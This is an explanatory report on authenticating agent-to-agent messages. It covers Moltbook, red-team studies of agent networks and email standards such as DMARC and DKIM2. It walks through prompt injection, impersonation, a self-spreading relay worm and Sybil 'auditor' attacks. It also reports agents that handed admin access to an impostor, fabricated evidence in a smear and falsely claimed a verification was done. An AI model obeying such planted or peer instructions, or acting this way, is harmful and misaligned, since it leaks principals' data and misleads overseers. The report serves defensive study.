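# Trust, authentication and spam filtering in networks of autonomous AI agents

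## What does an AI agent need to know before it trusts a message?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions and exchanges messages with little step-by-step human direction. It works in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the result and plans again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its operator is the person or company that runs it. A hobbyist who runs an assistant on a home computer is both. If a company runs assistants for a million customers, it is the operator of them all, and each customer is the principal of one.

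Agents reach one another mostly through channels that people built for themselves. An agent can have a mailbox or a chat account, fill in a web form, or send a request straight to another firm's software. Two newer protocols (shared rules for how programs exchange messages) are designed for agents. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the Model Context Protocol, which connects an agent to outside tools and data, to a November 2024 proposal by the AI company Anthropic. Google followed in April 2025 with the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, under which an agent publishes an agent card. The card is a file at a standard web address that gives the agent's name, contact address, skills and security requirements, and other agents read it before getting in touch. A card's reliability depends on whoever wrote it, and *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy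 Agent Networks* (2026) warns that malicious agents may exaggerate their skills or register names confusingly close to someone else's. Agents also meet on shared forums such as Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents.

Inside one company, staff can look up who set up any agent that messages them. Firms in a common marketplace can rely on its owner to vouch for the other members. In an open network, anyone can join and message strangers, with no common administrator to identify or vouch for them. Members cannot arrange trust pair by pair either, because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of agents (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*). A thousand agents make 499,500 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion.

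### A stranger asks a clinic for records

Suppose a clinic runs a booking agent like the one Amazon sells, which confirms who a patient is, checks insurance, books the visit and connects to the clinic's electronic health records. The clinic's agent gets a message from an agent it has never dealt with. That agent claims to act for one of the clinic's patients and asks for her records before she sees a specialist on Thursday.

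This scene is slightly ahead of common practice. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connected their agents to one another deliberately, but that consumers' agents were starting to appear as "users" of customer service lines. Hospitals expect them too. In *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026), Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer, Nabile Safdar, says that health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own. *At HIMSS26, Dr. Oz, CMS officials push agentic AI adoption* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026) reports that US health officials want patients to have agents quickly.

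Before it sends anything, the clinic's agent needs answers to five questions:

1. Who sent this?
2. For whom?
3. With what authority?
4. Is the sender honest?
5. Did I agree to be contacted?

US health privacy law already separates two of these. *Verifying the Identity and Authority of a Person* (Moore, 2013) explains that a clinic must verify both who is asking for records and that person's legal authority to have them, unless it already knows. In computing, checking who is asking is called authentication, and checking what the sender may do is called authorisation. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for agents and adds delegation, in which a principal grants an agent limited authority. Its proposed first project covers agents inside enterprises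 and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which pose the same problem as a stranger asking a clinic for records.

The name on an email or chat account is weak evidence of who sent a message, because the sender chooses it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own mailboxes, chat accounts and computers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. One researcher changed their display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In a channel where the researcher had already made suspicious requests, the agent compared the account numbers, which do not change with the name, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. There the agent accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and reassigned administrative access.

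A person at the clinic's front desk could show a face, a phone or a password. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that agents have nothing equivalent, because an agent's identity isn't tied to a single body and software can be cloned. An agent can instead have a pair of keys, which are two mathematically linked large numbers. The operator keeps one secret and publishes the other. To sign a message *m*, the agent's software feeds *m* and the secret key into a formula that produces a short code, the digital signature *s*. Anyone can then run a second formula, Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns yes or no. If even one character of the message has changed, the answer is no. Working out the secret key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing, so a yes means that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this text. It does not show whose key it is (a published record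 has to tie the key to a name), whether a thief has copied the key, or whether an eavesdropper is resending last week's valid request. The signed text needs a date or a number that the sender uses only once, so that the recipient can detect such replays.

If the signature is valid and the key belongs to a well-known company that sells personal assistants, the clinic knows the operator but not the principal. The principal could be the patient, her former husband or an insurer, since all of them can buy the same assistant. Verifying a person's name isn't enough either. Datavant, which handles record requests, lets patients prove who they are through the identity service ID.me. Biometric Update's *Datavant adds ID.me reusable identity to patient record requests* notes that Datavant and the healthcare provider must still match that person to the right medical record.

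Even if the principal really is the patient, she may have told her agent only to book appointments, or she may have let it fetch her records last spring and since changed her mind. Josephson (2026), in *Who is asking for the patient's data?*, describes requests that include a health plan's name, an individual's credentials and a stated purpose. The receiving organisation has to work out whether these belong together. In a demonstration by healthKERI, where Josephson is an executive, a health plan's representative presented a credential for their role, and the receiving organisation still reviewed it before approving the connection.

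Authority does not guarantee honesty either. In January 2026 the health records company Epic and several healthcare providers sued Health Gorilla, a health data network, and some of its clients over nearly 300,000 patient records. According to TechTarget, the plaintiffs allege that the defendants requested the records for treatment, then used them for other purposes, such as marketing them to lawyers in search of claimants. They also allege that the companies behind the requests set up new companies when caught. MedCity News (2026) reports further allegations of fictitious providers, shell websites and fake provider IDs, and notes that Health Gorilla denies the claims. No court finding supports the allegations here. Better identity checks might stop fake IDs like those alleged, but they would not stop a real, licensed provider from giving a false reason for requesting records.

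A genuine sender can also send a deceptive message without its principal knowing. The attack in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025) manipulated an agent into sending deceptive emails to its owner's contacts from the owner's real account. Those emails would pass every check on the account. Signatures don't reveal such manipulation either, because a key stays the same when someone tampers with the model or instructions behind it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) therefore lists as requirements a way to check which model and prompt are running and an identifier that another organisation can verify without prior contact.

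The last issue is consent, because an honest agent with full authority can still be unwelcome, for instance if it asks for the same records every ten minutes. The clinic publishes an address for patients, but whether that also invites their software is debatable. The clinic may eventually lose the option of refusing all agents. National Law Review describes a proposed US rule that would extend the legal meaning of "access" to health data to cover access by agentic AI. Requiring an introduction first can be slow. Josephson reports that Mark Scrimshire, a health technology executive, spent months connecting to hundreds of insurers, finding the right contact and arranging reviews at each before any data moved.

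A patient contacting a clinic for the first time cannot spend months building trust. If the clinic's agent trusts only known senders, it will struggle to let wanted strangers through, which is called the first-contact problem. Reid and colleagues advise treating any unknown counterparty on an open network as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems. That seems right for a bank transfer, but at a clinic it produces false positives, meaning wanted messages that a filter blocks, and the people shut out may be those with the least standard software. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but an agent that someone runs at home has no comparable issuer, so a missing credential is weak evidence of bad intent.

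### Names for the common attacks

Spam is bulk messages that recipients did not ask for. An agent that pitches billing software to every clinic in the country is spamming, even if it signs each message and the software is good. Impersonation is posing as someone else, as the false Chris did. Phishing uses deception, usually impersonation, to get a recipient to give up secrets or take a harmful action. The records request is phishing if it comes from a data thief pretending to act for the patient.

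In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to pose as many parties. Reid and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that registers identities A, B and C, uses them to report good dealings with a fourth identity, D, and then approaches strangers as D. A clinic that looked D up would find a well-reviewed counterparty. Signatures alone don't help, since keys are very easy to make and all four identities can sign validly. The clinic would need to know that all four belong to one principal.

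Prompt injection is text in a message or page that an AI model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, the records request might include a line telling the clinic's agent to skip its identity check. A model may act on that line even though a receptionist would find it odd.

### What changes when a model does the reading

A language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts are orders. In a test from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a user asked an email assistant to check the inbox and deal with any pending requests. An attacker had planted an email containing a fake earlier conversation in which the user told the assistant to forward login codes. The assistant found a real code and forwarded it to the attacker.

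The same weakness can undo successful authentication. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports emails whose body text imitated the format in which the assistant receives its mail, including a false sender. When asked who had written, assistants built on ChatGPT and Claude named the false sender, even though the mail system had the correct one. So the clinic should verify the sender and store the result where the message's text cannot overwrite it.

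Reading a message also costs money. A person can discard junk after a glance at the subject line, but a model has to process text to judge it, and its operator pays by the token, a unit of about three-quarters of an English word. Shapira and colleagues had someone who owned neither of two agents tell them to answer each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or perhaps 45,000 words. The bill was small, but it is worrying that an outsider could start the exchange and that neither agent ended it. Email spammers pay little to send messages that take up recipients' attention. Messages to an agent also use computing that its operator pays for, so a sender who wants to run up the bill can keep writing.

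Reid and colleagues warn that failures can spread through connected agents faster than a human can intervene, and that many copies of one agent share its flaws. A wording that fools one clinic's booking agent will probably work at every clinic that bought the same product, whereas a con artist who fools one receptionist has to start again with the next. An attacker's agent can also try thousands of wordings overnight. Software also has some advantages. It can check a signature on every message, where a person would get bored, and few receptionists would have compared the account numbers behind two people called Chris.

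Finally, the agent often holds information an attacker wants. One of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* managed a mailbox into which the researchers had planted personal details. It refused when a stranger asked for the Social Security number in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, a bank account and medical information. The refusal seems to have depended on how the request was phrased, when it should have depended on who was asking. Organisations can limit the damage before any message arrives. Reid and colleagues suggest that those with public-facing agents restrict the actions the agents can take, so that mistakes stay small. A clinic's booking agent, for example, needs the calendar but may not need the medical records, and a stranger cannot persuade it to send records it cannot open.

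## What has happened when agents were put on shared networks?

Moltbook, which opened on January 28, 2026, is the best-documented place where strangers' agents have met. People may read the site, but only agents may post on its topic boards, comment and vote. The votes add up to a score called karma. To enroll an agent, a person points it to an instruction file. The agent then registers, and the site issues it an access token, a long secret string that the agent's software sends with each post. Anyone who has the token can post as that agent.

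Matt Schlicht, who created the site, designed it around OpenClaw. This open-source program connects a language model to its owner's files, accounts and chat apps and runs the model at set intervals. An OpenClaw agent that follows the instruction file fetches the newest posts every 30 minutes, so strangers' text reaches the model all day without the owner opening anything.

### How many of the members were agents?

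On January 31, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed Moltbook as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in code that the site sends to every browser, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Such keys are safe to expose if the database limits what they open, but nobody had set those limits. The researchers could read about 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. They could also edit any post, and they changed one to confirm this. Moltbook closed the holes in a little over three hours. It also temporarily took the site offline and reset every token, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*.

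A thief with one of those tokens would have passed as the real agent. This was possible partly because the site kept a copy of every secret. If agents had signed their posts with key pairs, the database would have held only public keys, and a thief with read-only access could not have posted as anyone.

The database also showed that the 1.5 million registered agents Moltbook advertised belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register as many agents as they liked with a short script, and the site could not check whether an "agent" was a model or a person with a script. Tran (2026) points out in *Lessons from Moltbook* that any account could be genuine, hijacked, scripted or human, and that an operator with many accounts can deny owning them.

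Registration numbers are a poor guide to whether posts came from agents acting on their own or from people prompting them. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell the two apart by the timing of posts. An agent that runs on a schedule posts at fairly regular intervals, and a person who prompts it at arbitrary times makes those intervals less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals by their average, so an agent posting exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% fell in the autonomous range, 36.8% fell in the human one, and the rest were unclear. Li also examined six themes that had spread widely, including a lobster religion and talk of machine consciousness, and traced none of them to a clearly autonomous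 account.

Regular timing is evidence only of a timer, so the method would count a script that reposts one advertisement every hour as autonomous. Three posts also give only two intervals to compare. Still, other evidence points the same way. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used nine days of public data on 27,269 agents and found that activity rose and fell with North American and European business hours, although software can run at any hour. About 13.7% of the agents showed signs of a common controller, such as numbered names, duplicate text or matching hours of activity. One group posted the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times under 136 names.

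### What they posted

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) takes the view that it may not matter much to a recipient whether a person or a model wrote a malicious post. To measure how much of the site was harmful, the researchers collected 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days and had a language model sort them.

| Category | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 186,891 | 81.72% |
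| Toxic (insults, harassment) | 8,453 | 3.7% |
| Manipulative (false authority, urgency, fear) | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious (scams, theft of keys, harmful commands) | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, no type assigned | 513 | 0.22% |

10a Labs classified 18.28% of posts as harmful. Seven in ten of those were in the manipulative category, where human reviewers disagreed with the model most often, and 10a Labs warns that this category may be too broad. Without it, the harmful share drops to a little over 5%. The 1.48% figure for malicious posts is more reliable, because a security specialist checked the posts that the model had flagged as malicious. These included requests for secret keys, instructions to install unvetted add-ons, commands that would run unknown code on the owner's computer, and offers of free model access that would have routed everything the agent read through a stranger's server.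 Many appeared on ordinary boards about tools and trading, which a working agent has reason to visit.

A few accounts produced much of the junk. On January 31, two accounts, probably run by one operator, put up 7,179 posts, about 3% of everything posted in the seventeen days. They posted 4,999 times in the worst minute. Some of those posts imitated system messages to get readers' agents to upvote and follow. Tran cites an assessment of the first 72 hours that flagged 506 prompt injections, most of them from a single actor.

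Moltbook introduced an entry test in early February, after those bursts. The test is a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to show that the poster is a machine. 10a Labs notes that a person can solve it by hand or have a language model do it. Even a perfect version would do little to stop the spam, which came from a script.

Whether attacks succeed is harder to measure. Zhang and colleagues searched posts and comments for attack patterns and found 15,915. Deceptive appeals made up 31.9% of them and classic prompt injection only 3.7%, but these are shares of attempts, which may have had no effect. The same paper reports that attack posts averaged 309 points, against 51 for other posts, but four posts with between 586,000 and 731,000 points each must account for more than half of the attack group's total. Somebody probably inflated the votes, since the highest-scoring post had about 27 times as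 many points as there were agents in the data, and another post had published code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. The replies may be more informative. Of the responses to attacks, 7.5% were warnings or reports, 4.9% went along with the attack, and 17% treated it as an interesting philosophical topic.

### Getting a thousand agents to open a link

*Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, by the security firm Zenity Labs, describes a campaign to get other people's agents to visit a harmless web page that logged each visitor. The first handwritten post drew some visits. When the researchers posted it again, Moltbook suspended the account for duplication, so they continued in a lab. They saved copies of Moltbook's list of newest posts, replaced one post with a candidate of their own, and had test agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus read the altered list.

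The test agents largely ignored posts that used simple prompt injection, and skipped or downvoted pushy posts. Posts in English that told a story about investigating the agent network, ended with an open question or discussed agents' own settings did much better.

On the live site, cryptocurrency spam pushed new posts off the list within five to ten minutes, and an established account could post only every 30 minutes. The researchers responded by opening more accounts, which was easy, varying the wording of their posts to avoid the duplicate check, and upvoting the posts from their own accounts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers. In less than a week the page logged over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. Some agents republished variations of the posts unprompted.

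The count is of addresses, which may differ from the number of agents because one agent can use several addresses and several agents can share one. Owners also want their agents to open links, and the page asked for nothing more. The test therefore shows that strangers could reach agents and steer them to a page, but not how many of those agents would then have run a command or handed over a key. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* documents real attempts to get agents to take harmful actions, in which an emotional post drew agents to an account whose other posts hid instructions for transferring cryptocurrency. Some agents posted warnings underneath. Zenity Labs did not verify that any transfer happened, and 10a Labs did not try to measure compromise, so neither study confirms that a Moltbook post cost an owner money.

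### What became of Moltbook

Meta confirmed on March 10, 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, whose two founders joined Meta's AI research division, according to TechRadar. The site has kept running. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments and counted about 185,000 active agents, a small fraction of the millions registered.

In October the Brazilian magazine Exame took a new sample of 24,538 posts from four fixed times of day since the site's launch. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) reports that ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, compared with 6% for the top ten during the site's viral phase. Three of the accounts it studied posted about every three minutes, although the public limit is one post per 30 minutes, and Exame could not establish whether they had exemptions. The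 share of posts about consciousness fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, while the share about security and permissions rose from 6.8% to 13.8%. A popular subject in September was whether approvals given to agents should expire.

Moltbook now lets owners claim their agents by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. Of 2.92 million registered agents, 214,000 (7.3%) had a verified human owner. Verification helps somewhat to identify who is behind an account, but one person can still hold several email and X accounts.

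### Microsoft's internal network

Outsiders studying Moltbook could see the posts but hardly ever what an agent did next. Microsoft's researchers attacked a platform inside their own company and could read its logs. *Red-teaming a network of agents* (Microsoft Research, 2026) describes over 100 agents on the platform, each acting for a human principal and waking every few minutes. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models and could post on a forum, send direct messages, pay one another and trade. The platform had a vote-based reputation system, a 30-minute wait between posts, and limits on tool use. The agents had been interacting for weeks before the tests.

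The researchers first sent one agent a self-spreading message disguised as a relay game. It contained instructions to look up the agent's principal's private wallet data, send the data back, pick another agent from the directory and pass the same instructions on. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had caused over 100 model calls, all billed to the victims' principals. Unlike earlier computer worms, the message didn't need a software flaw to spread, only agents that do what their peers ask.

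The smear also began with a single agent. The attacker got an agent in good standing to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote and comment. The thread reached 299 comments from 42 agents, 108 of them written by the original poster. Other agents made up supporting evidence, including claims that the target had been probing for access. An agent that objected to the pile-on received more downvotes than upvotes. Because the attacker never posted, anyone who checked the author of the accusation would have found a real agent with a real principal, who had neither written nor approved it.

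For another attack, the researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names. All three contacted each victim about an invented audit, using different words, and each named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. This was a Sybil attack that exploited the victim's caution, since a victim that tried to verify the story would be asking the attacker. One victim received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had corresponded with, summaries of the conversations, and timestamps. Another inserted text supplied by the attacker into its own standing instructions. A third reported that it had already completed the verification, but according to the logs it had not. Some refused, and one of them noted that several agents telling the same story does not authenticate any of them.

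In the last attack, the researchers never contacted the victim. They told an uninvolved agent to help a colleague's agent settle in and to report back on the colleague's set-up. The uninvolved agent wrote its own friendlier, more detailed request, with several questions. Over five messages it collected the colleague's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, and passed everything back. The victim's agent had dealt only with a genuine peer, and no message after the first step contained any trace of the attacker.

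A few agents became more careful without anyone telling them to. One began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, though its instructions contained only a general line about protecting private data. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but Microsoft Research had no comparison group of agents that had not seen the post and did not report refusal rates from before and after it. The statement also spread the same way as the smear, through a popular post, so an attacker could spread a persuasive set of norms too.

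Microsoft Research presents all this as case studies. Six agents are a small group, and Microsoft Research gives no compliance rate for the false auditors beyond "many agents complied" and doesn't break the results down by model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may resist more of these attacks. The agents also shared one company's platform, where trusting a colleague is more reasonable than on an open network.

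### Impostors and borrowed authority

The two-week experiment of Shapira and colleagues was smaller still, but it gave outsiders more freedom to improvise. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Several researchers posed as an owner and failed before one, renamed "Chris", took over an agent by contacting it in a new private channel, where it no longer showed its earlier suspicion. The paper suggests writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's instructions, which would work on that chat service but not on every channel an agent uses.

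Later, a researcher used the same trick to make an agent spread a false accusation. Posing as the owner, the researcher reported an emergency involving a dangerous man, who did not exist, and asked the agent to tell others. The agent emailed its entire contact list and other people, and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension prevented it. Recipients had good reason to take the message seriously because it came from the agent's real address.

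An impersonator can also accuse the real owner of being the impostor. A researcher emailed the two Claude agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that someone had stolen the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly refused to believe it. They then checked by asking the chat account's user whether they were still the owner, and took the yes as proof. A thief would also have said yes, and a real owner who had lost the account would have had no way to convince the agents. The agents also cited each other's agreement as reassurance, though both relied on the same account.

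One outsider, a researcher, took control of an agent without impersonating anyone. The researcher persuaded the agent to help write rules for its chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The rules were in an online document that the researcher could still edit, and the researcher then added "holidays", each with prescribed behaviour. When reminded of the date, the agent tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people whom the document listed as banned. Without being prompted, it shared the link with another agent, which gave the rules a way to spread.

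Other attempts failed. One agent refused to broadcast a message with hidden instructions to other agents, even after more than fourteen variations, including fake system commands. Another refused to forge an email's sender. One of the two Claude agents noticed that a researcher had made the same request to both and warned the other, which had already complied. The two then agreed on a stricter policy.

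Agents' warnings about each other can also be false. One agent wrecked its own mail set-up to hide a secret at the request of the person who had told it the secret. Another agent on Moltbook then falsely accused it of credential theft on a public "arrests" list. The accused agent had no obvious place to appeal.

Shapira and colleagues tried things until something broke, did not record every failed attempt, and gave the agents very broad permissions. They did not set out to estimate failure rates, and with so few agents, the contrast between models is only suggestive.

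### Where each failure belongs

These incidents can be set against the five questions that the clinic's agent had to answer.

The false "Chris" and the exposed Moltbook tokens made it hard to know who had sent a message, and they are the failures that better authentication would most directly address. Signing every message would not have stopped any of the four attacks on Microsoft's network, because the attackers used accounts they had properly registered or worked through agents whose identity was genuine.

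In these cases, it was unclear whom an agent was acting for. On Moltbook, 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million accounts, and most accounts still have no verified owner. The three auditors would have been much less convincing if their victim could have seen that one principal controlled them all. The medical case is harder to solve this way, because the go-between's credentials would have identified its own principal, who didn't know it was asking.

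In the largest group of cases, agents acted on requests or changes from someone who had no authority to make them. The six agents that gave away wallet data did not mistake the sender for their principal, but they followed a request that no peer had the right to make. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, an agent gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to that person, after the person described the need as urgent. The agent with the editable rulebook also kept treating an outsider's changes as binding.

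*Is the sender honest?* The smear, the invented audit and the emergency about a fictitious man all depended on false statements that the recipients could not easily check. The agents that did check often asked someone the attacker controlled. Moltbook's cryptocurrency bait is similar, but the number of victims is unknown.

Agents on both networks were contacted without their consent. On Moltbook, 4,999 unrequested posts in one minute pushed honest members' posts out of sight before most agents woke up to read them. On Microsoft's network, the relay game exposed its victims' secrets and used up their tool budgets.

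## What did email and the telephone network gain by authenticating senders?

Email systems needed to identify senders decades before AI agents did. Mail servers exchange messages using SMTP, a protocol that dates from 1982. The sending server connects, states a return address and a recipient, and transmits the message. The return address, or envelope address, is where the receiving server reports a failed delivery. The message itself contains a separate "From" line, which shows the sender to the person reading it.

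SMTP does not require proof of either address. The early network mostly connected universities and research laboratories, whose machines routinely relayed mail for one another. A legitimate message could therefore arrive from a computer unconnected to its author, and a server that required the computer to match the sender's address would have refused a lot of wanted mail. Thieves who later joined the network could put a bank's address in the From line as easily as the bank could.

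### Three checks on one message

A bank that owns the domain bank.example might hire a mailing company, mailer.example, to send its customers a notice. The From line shows an address at bank.example, but the envelope address is at mailer.example because the mailing company wants to handle failed deliveries itself. The receiving server runs three checks that all rely on DNS, the internet's public directory, where domain owners can publish records about their domains.

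The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the envelope address. A domain's owner publishes a list of the network addresses that may send its mail. The receiving server fetches the list for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the connecting computer is on it. The mailing company's computer is on the mailing company's list, so SPF passes for mailer.example without involving the bank.

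DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), which dates from 2007, adds a digital signature. The mailing company holds a secret key, and the bank has published the matching public key in the records of bank.example. Before sending, the company's software computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes) of the message body. It then signs the hash together with header lines such as From, and labels the signature with the domain bank.example. The receiving server fetches the public key, checks the signature and recomputes the hash. Both checks succeed, so DKIM passes for bank.example. The bank can end the arrangement by deleting the public key.

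SPF and DKIM do not stop forgery by themselves. A thief can set up both for thief.example and still write bank.example in the From line. Both checks then pass for a domain that the reader may never see. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) closes this gap by tying the results to the From line. The receiving server takes the From domain, *F*, and looks for a DMARC record that its owner has published. If there is one, the message passes when at least one of these is true:

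- SPF passes for a domain that aligns with *F*.
- DKIM passes for a domain that aligns with *F*.

*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current standard, defines two kinds of alignment. Strict alignment requires identical domains. Relaxed alignment, the default, requires only that both domains fall under the same organisation's domain, so news.bank.example aligns with bank.example. In the bank's message, mailer.example does not align with bank.example, but the DKIM domain does, so DMARC passes.

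The bank also uses its DMARC record to state what it would like receivers to do with mail that fails. The policy "none" expresses no preference, "quarantine" marks failures as suspicious, and "reject" asks receivers to refuse them. The bank can request regular reports on all mail that uses its name, which reveal forgeries and any forgotten system of its own that sends mail without proper set-up. Herr and Levine expect some domain owners to need many months of reports before they can safely ask for rejection.

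The same checks turn out differently for other messages:

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief sends from thief.example and writes bank.example in the From line | Passes for thief.example | Passes for thief.example | Fails |
| A thief registers bank-alerts.example and sends from it | Passes for bank-alerts.example | Passes for bank-alerts.example | Passes |
| A university forwards the bank's notice, unchanged, to a graduate's current mailbox | Fails | Passes for bank.example | Passes |
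| A mailing list adds a footer to a bank employee's message and sends it to subscribers | Passes for the list's domain | Fails for bank.example | Fails |

### Look-alike domains

Messages from the thief who registered bank-alerts.example pass every check because they do come from that domain. Herr and Levine place both look-alike domain names and display names outside DMARC's scope. A display name is the free text, such as "Example Bank", that mail programs show beside the address or instead of it. DMARC also ignores the part of the address before the @ sign, so it cannot distinguish the bank's chief executive from anyone else who can send through the bank's systems.

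A DMARC pass means that a domain's owner authorised the use of the domain's name in the message. Herr and Levine stress that a pass implies no judgement of the message or the owner, and that receivers may still refuse mail that passes. Shapira and colleagues tricked an agent into emailing a false accusation to its contacts. The agent wrote from its own genuine address, so these checks would not have caught the emails.

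Authentication gives the receiver a name to hold responsible. Without it, complaints about mail from bank.example meant little, since anyone could have written it. With DMARC, a receiver can credit or blame the domain for mail that passes and leave mail that fails out of the domain's record. Authentication does not show that the domain's owner has good intentions, and a thief whose domain has collected too many complaints can register another one.

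Software should handle look-alike domains better than people do, because it can compare names character by character. If the clinic's agent has a list of the assistant companies it deals with, a domain that differs by one letter is not on the list. That helps less at first contact, when there may be no earlier name to compare. A language model that judges whether a sender "looks like" a known company may also make the same mistake as a person.

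### Forwarding and mailing lists

The graduate in the table has given the bank a university address that relays mail to a personal mailbox. The relayed mail fails SPF because the university's computer makes the final connection and isn't on the mailing company's list. It usually still passes DKIM because the text hasn't changed. Herr and Levine therefore require domain owners who ask for rejection to sign their mail with DKIM rather than rely on SPF alone.

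Mailing lists cause more trouble because they often alter messages, for instance by adding a footer or a subject tag. The hash then no longer matches, so DKIM fails, and SPF passes only for the list's domain. If the author's domain has a reject policy, the subscribers' mail providers may refuse the message. The list software treats these refusals as a sign that the mailboxes no longer work and may unsubscribe their owners, even though they did not send or forge anything.

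Herr and Levine advise domains whose users post to mailing lists not to ask for rejection, and they forbid receivers to reject a message because of that policy alone. They also concede that few receivers take such care and that their advice probably won't change this. Large consumer mail services began asking for rejection about ten years ago, and in response many lists now replace the author's address in the From line with the list's own address or an altered version of the author's. This lets honest mail through but hides the author's real address from the reader, even though the system was meant to establish who is writing.

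The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an attempt to fix this. Under ARC, each server that handles a message records the authentication results on arrival, then signs the record and the message before passing them on. A subscriber's provider could then see that DKIM had passed for bank.example when the message reached the mailing list, before the list added its footer.

The weakness of Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) is that a spammer can also run a "mailing list" and sign a statement that a forged message was genuine. A receiver therefore has to know which servers sign truthful statements. In *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, Adams and Levine (2026) conclude that a signature does not establish trust in the signer. They recommend ending the ARC experiment because, in ten years, nobody built a reputation system for the huge and changing population of forwarders. Receivers that used ARC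 kept lists of servers they already trusted, which worked between partners and inside single companies but not across the open internet. ARC also recorded that a server had changed a message, but not what it had changed.

Their proposal is a draft and has opponents. In the working group's discussion, Seth (2026) reported evidence of strong adoption of ARC and argued that it should stay until something replaces it. Gmail still requires ARC headers on forwarded and mailing-list messages, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

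The likely replacement is DKIM2, which engineers at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail are drafting. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, the version of November 1, make each signature cover the envelope addresses as well as the message. The bank employee's message to the mailing list would travel like this:

1. The bank's server signs the message, the time, its envelope address and the recipient, which is the list's address.
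2. The list adds its footer and records a "recipe" for removing it. It computes new hashes and adds its own signature, which names the subscriber as the recipient.
3. The subscriber's provider checks that the list's signature names the address to which the message is actually going. It also checks that the list's domain matches the recipient in the bank's signature, so that the chain has no gap.
4. The provider follows the recipe to recover the original text and checks the bank's signature against it.

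The provider then knows what the bank employee wrote and what the list added, so it can blame the list for the additions. The provider can test the recipe, unlike a signed ARC note.

Signing the recipient's address also makes replay harder. Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang (2025) explain in *DKIM2* that the original DKIM does not require the signed text to show who should receive the message. An attacker can therefore obtain one harmful message with a respected domain's valid signature and resend it to millions of people. Under DKIM2, a signature expires after 14 days, and anyone who passes a message on has to sign as an intermediary. A large provider can also count copies of the same original, but Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that a small provider that receives only one copy cannot detect replay this way.

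The recipes are the more contested part. The *DKIM2 Deployment Profile* (2026), an individual engineer's IETF draft, endorses signing the envelope at every step but questions the recipes for message bodies. Some changes are impractical to describe, such as those made by a security gateway that strips attachments and rewrites links. The receiver then falls back on its own policy. As with DMARC, a message that passes every DKIM2 check may still be worthless or malicious.

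### How senders came to adopt the checks

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, first published DMARC in 2015 as RFC 7489, which had only informational status. DMARC joined the standards track in May 2026 with RFC 9989 (RFC Editor, 2026). Two companion documents, RFC 9990 and RFC 9991, cover summary reports and reports on individual failures. By then, large mailbox providers had already been the main source of pressure to adopt DMARC.

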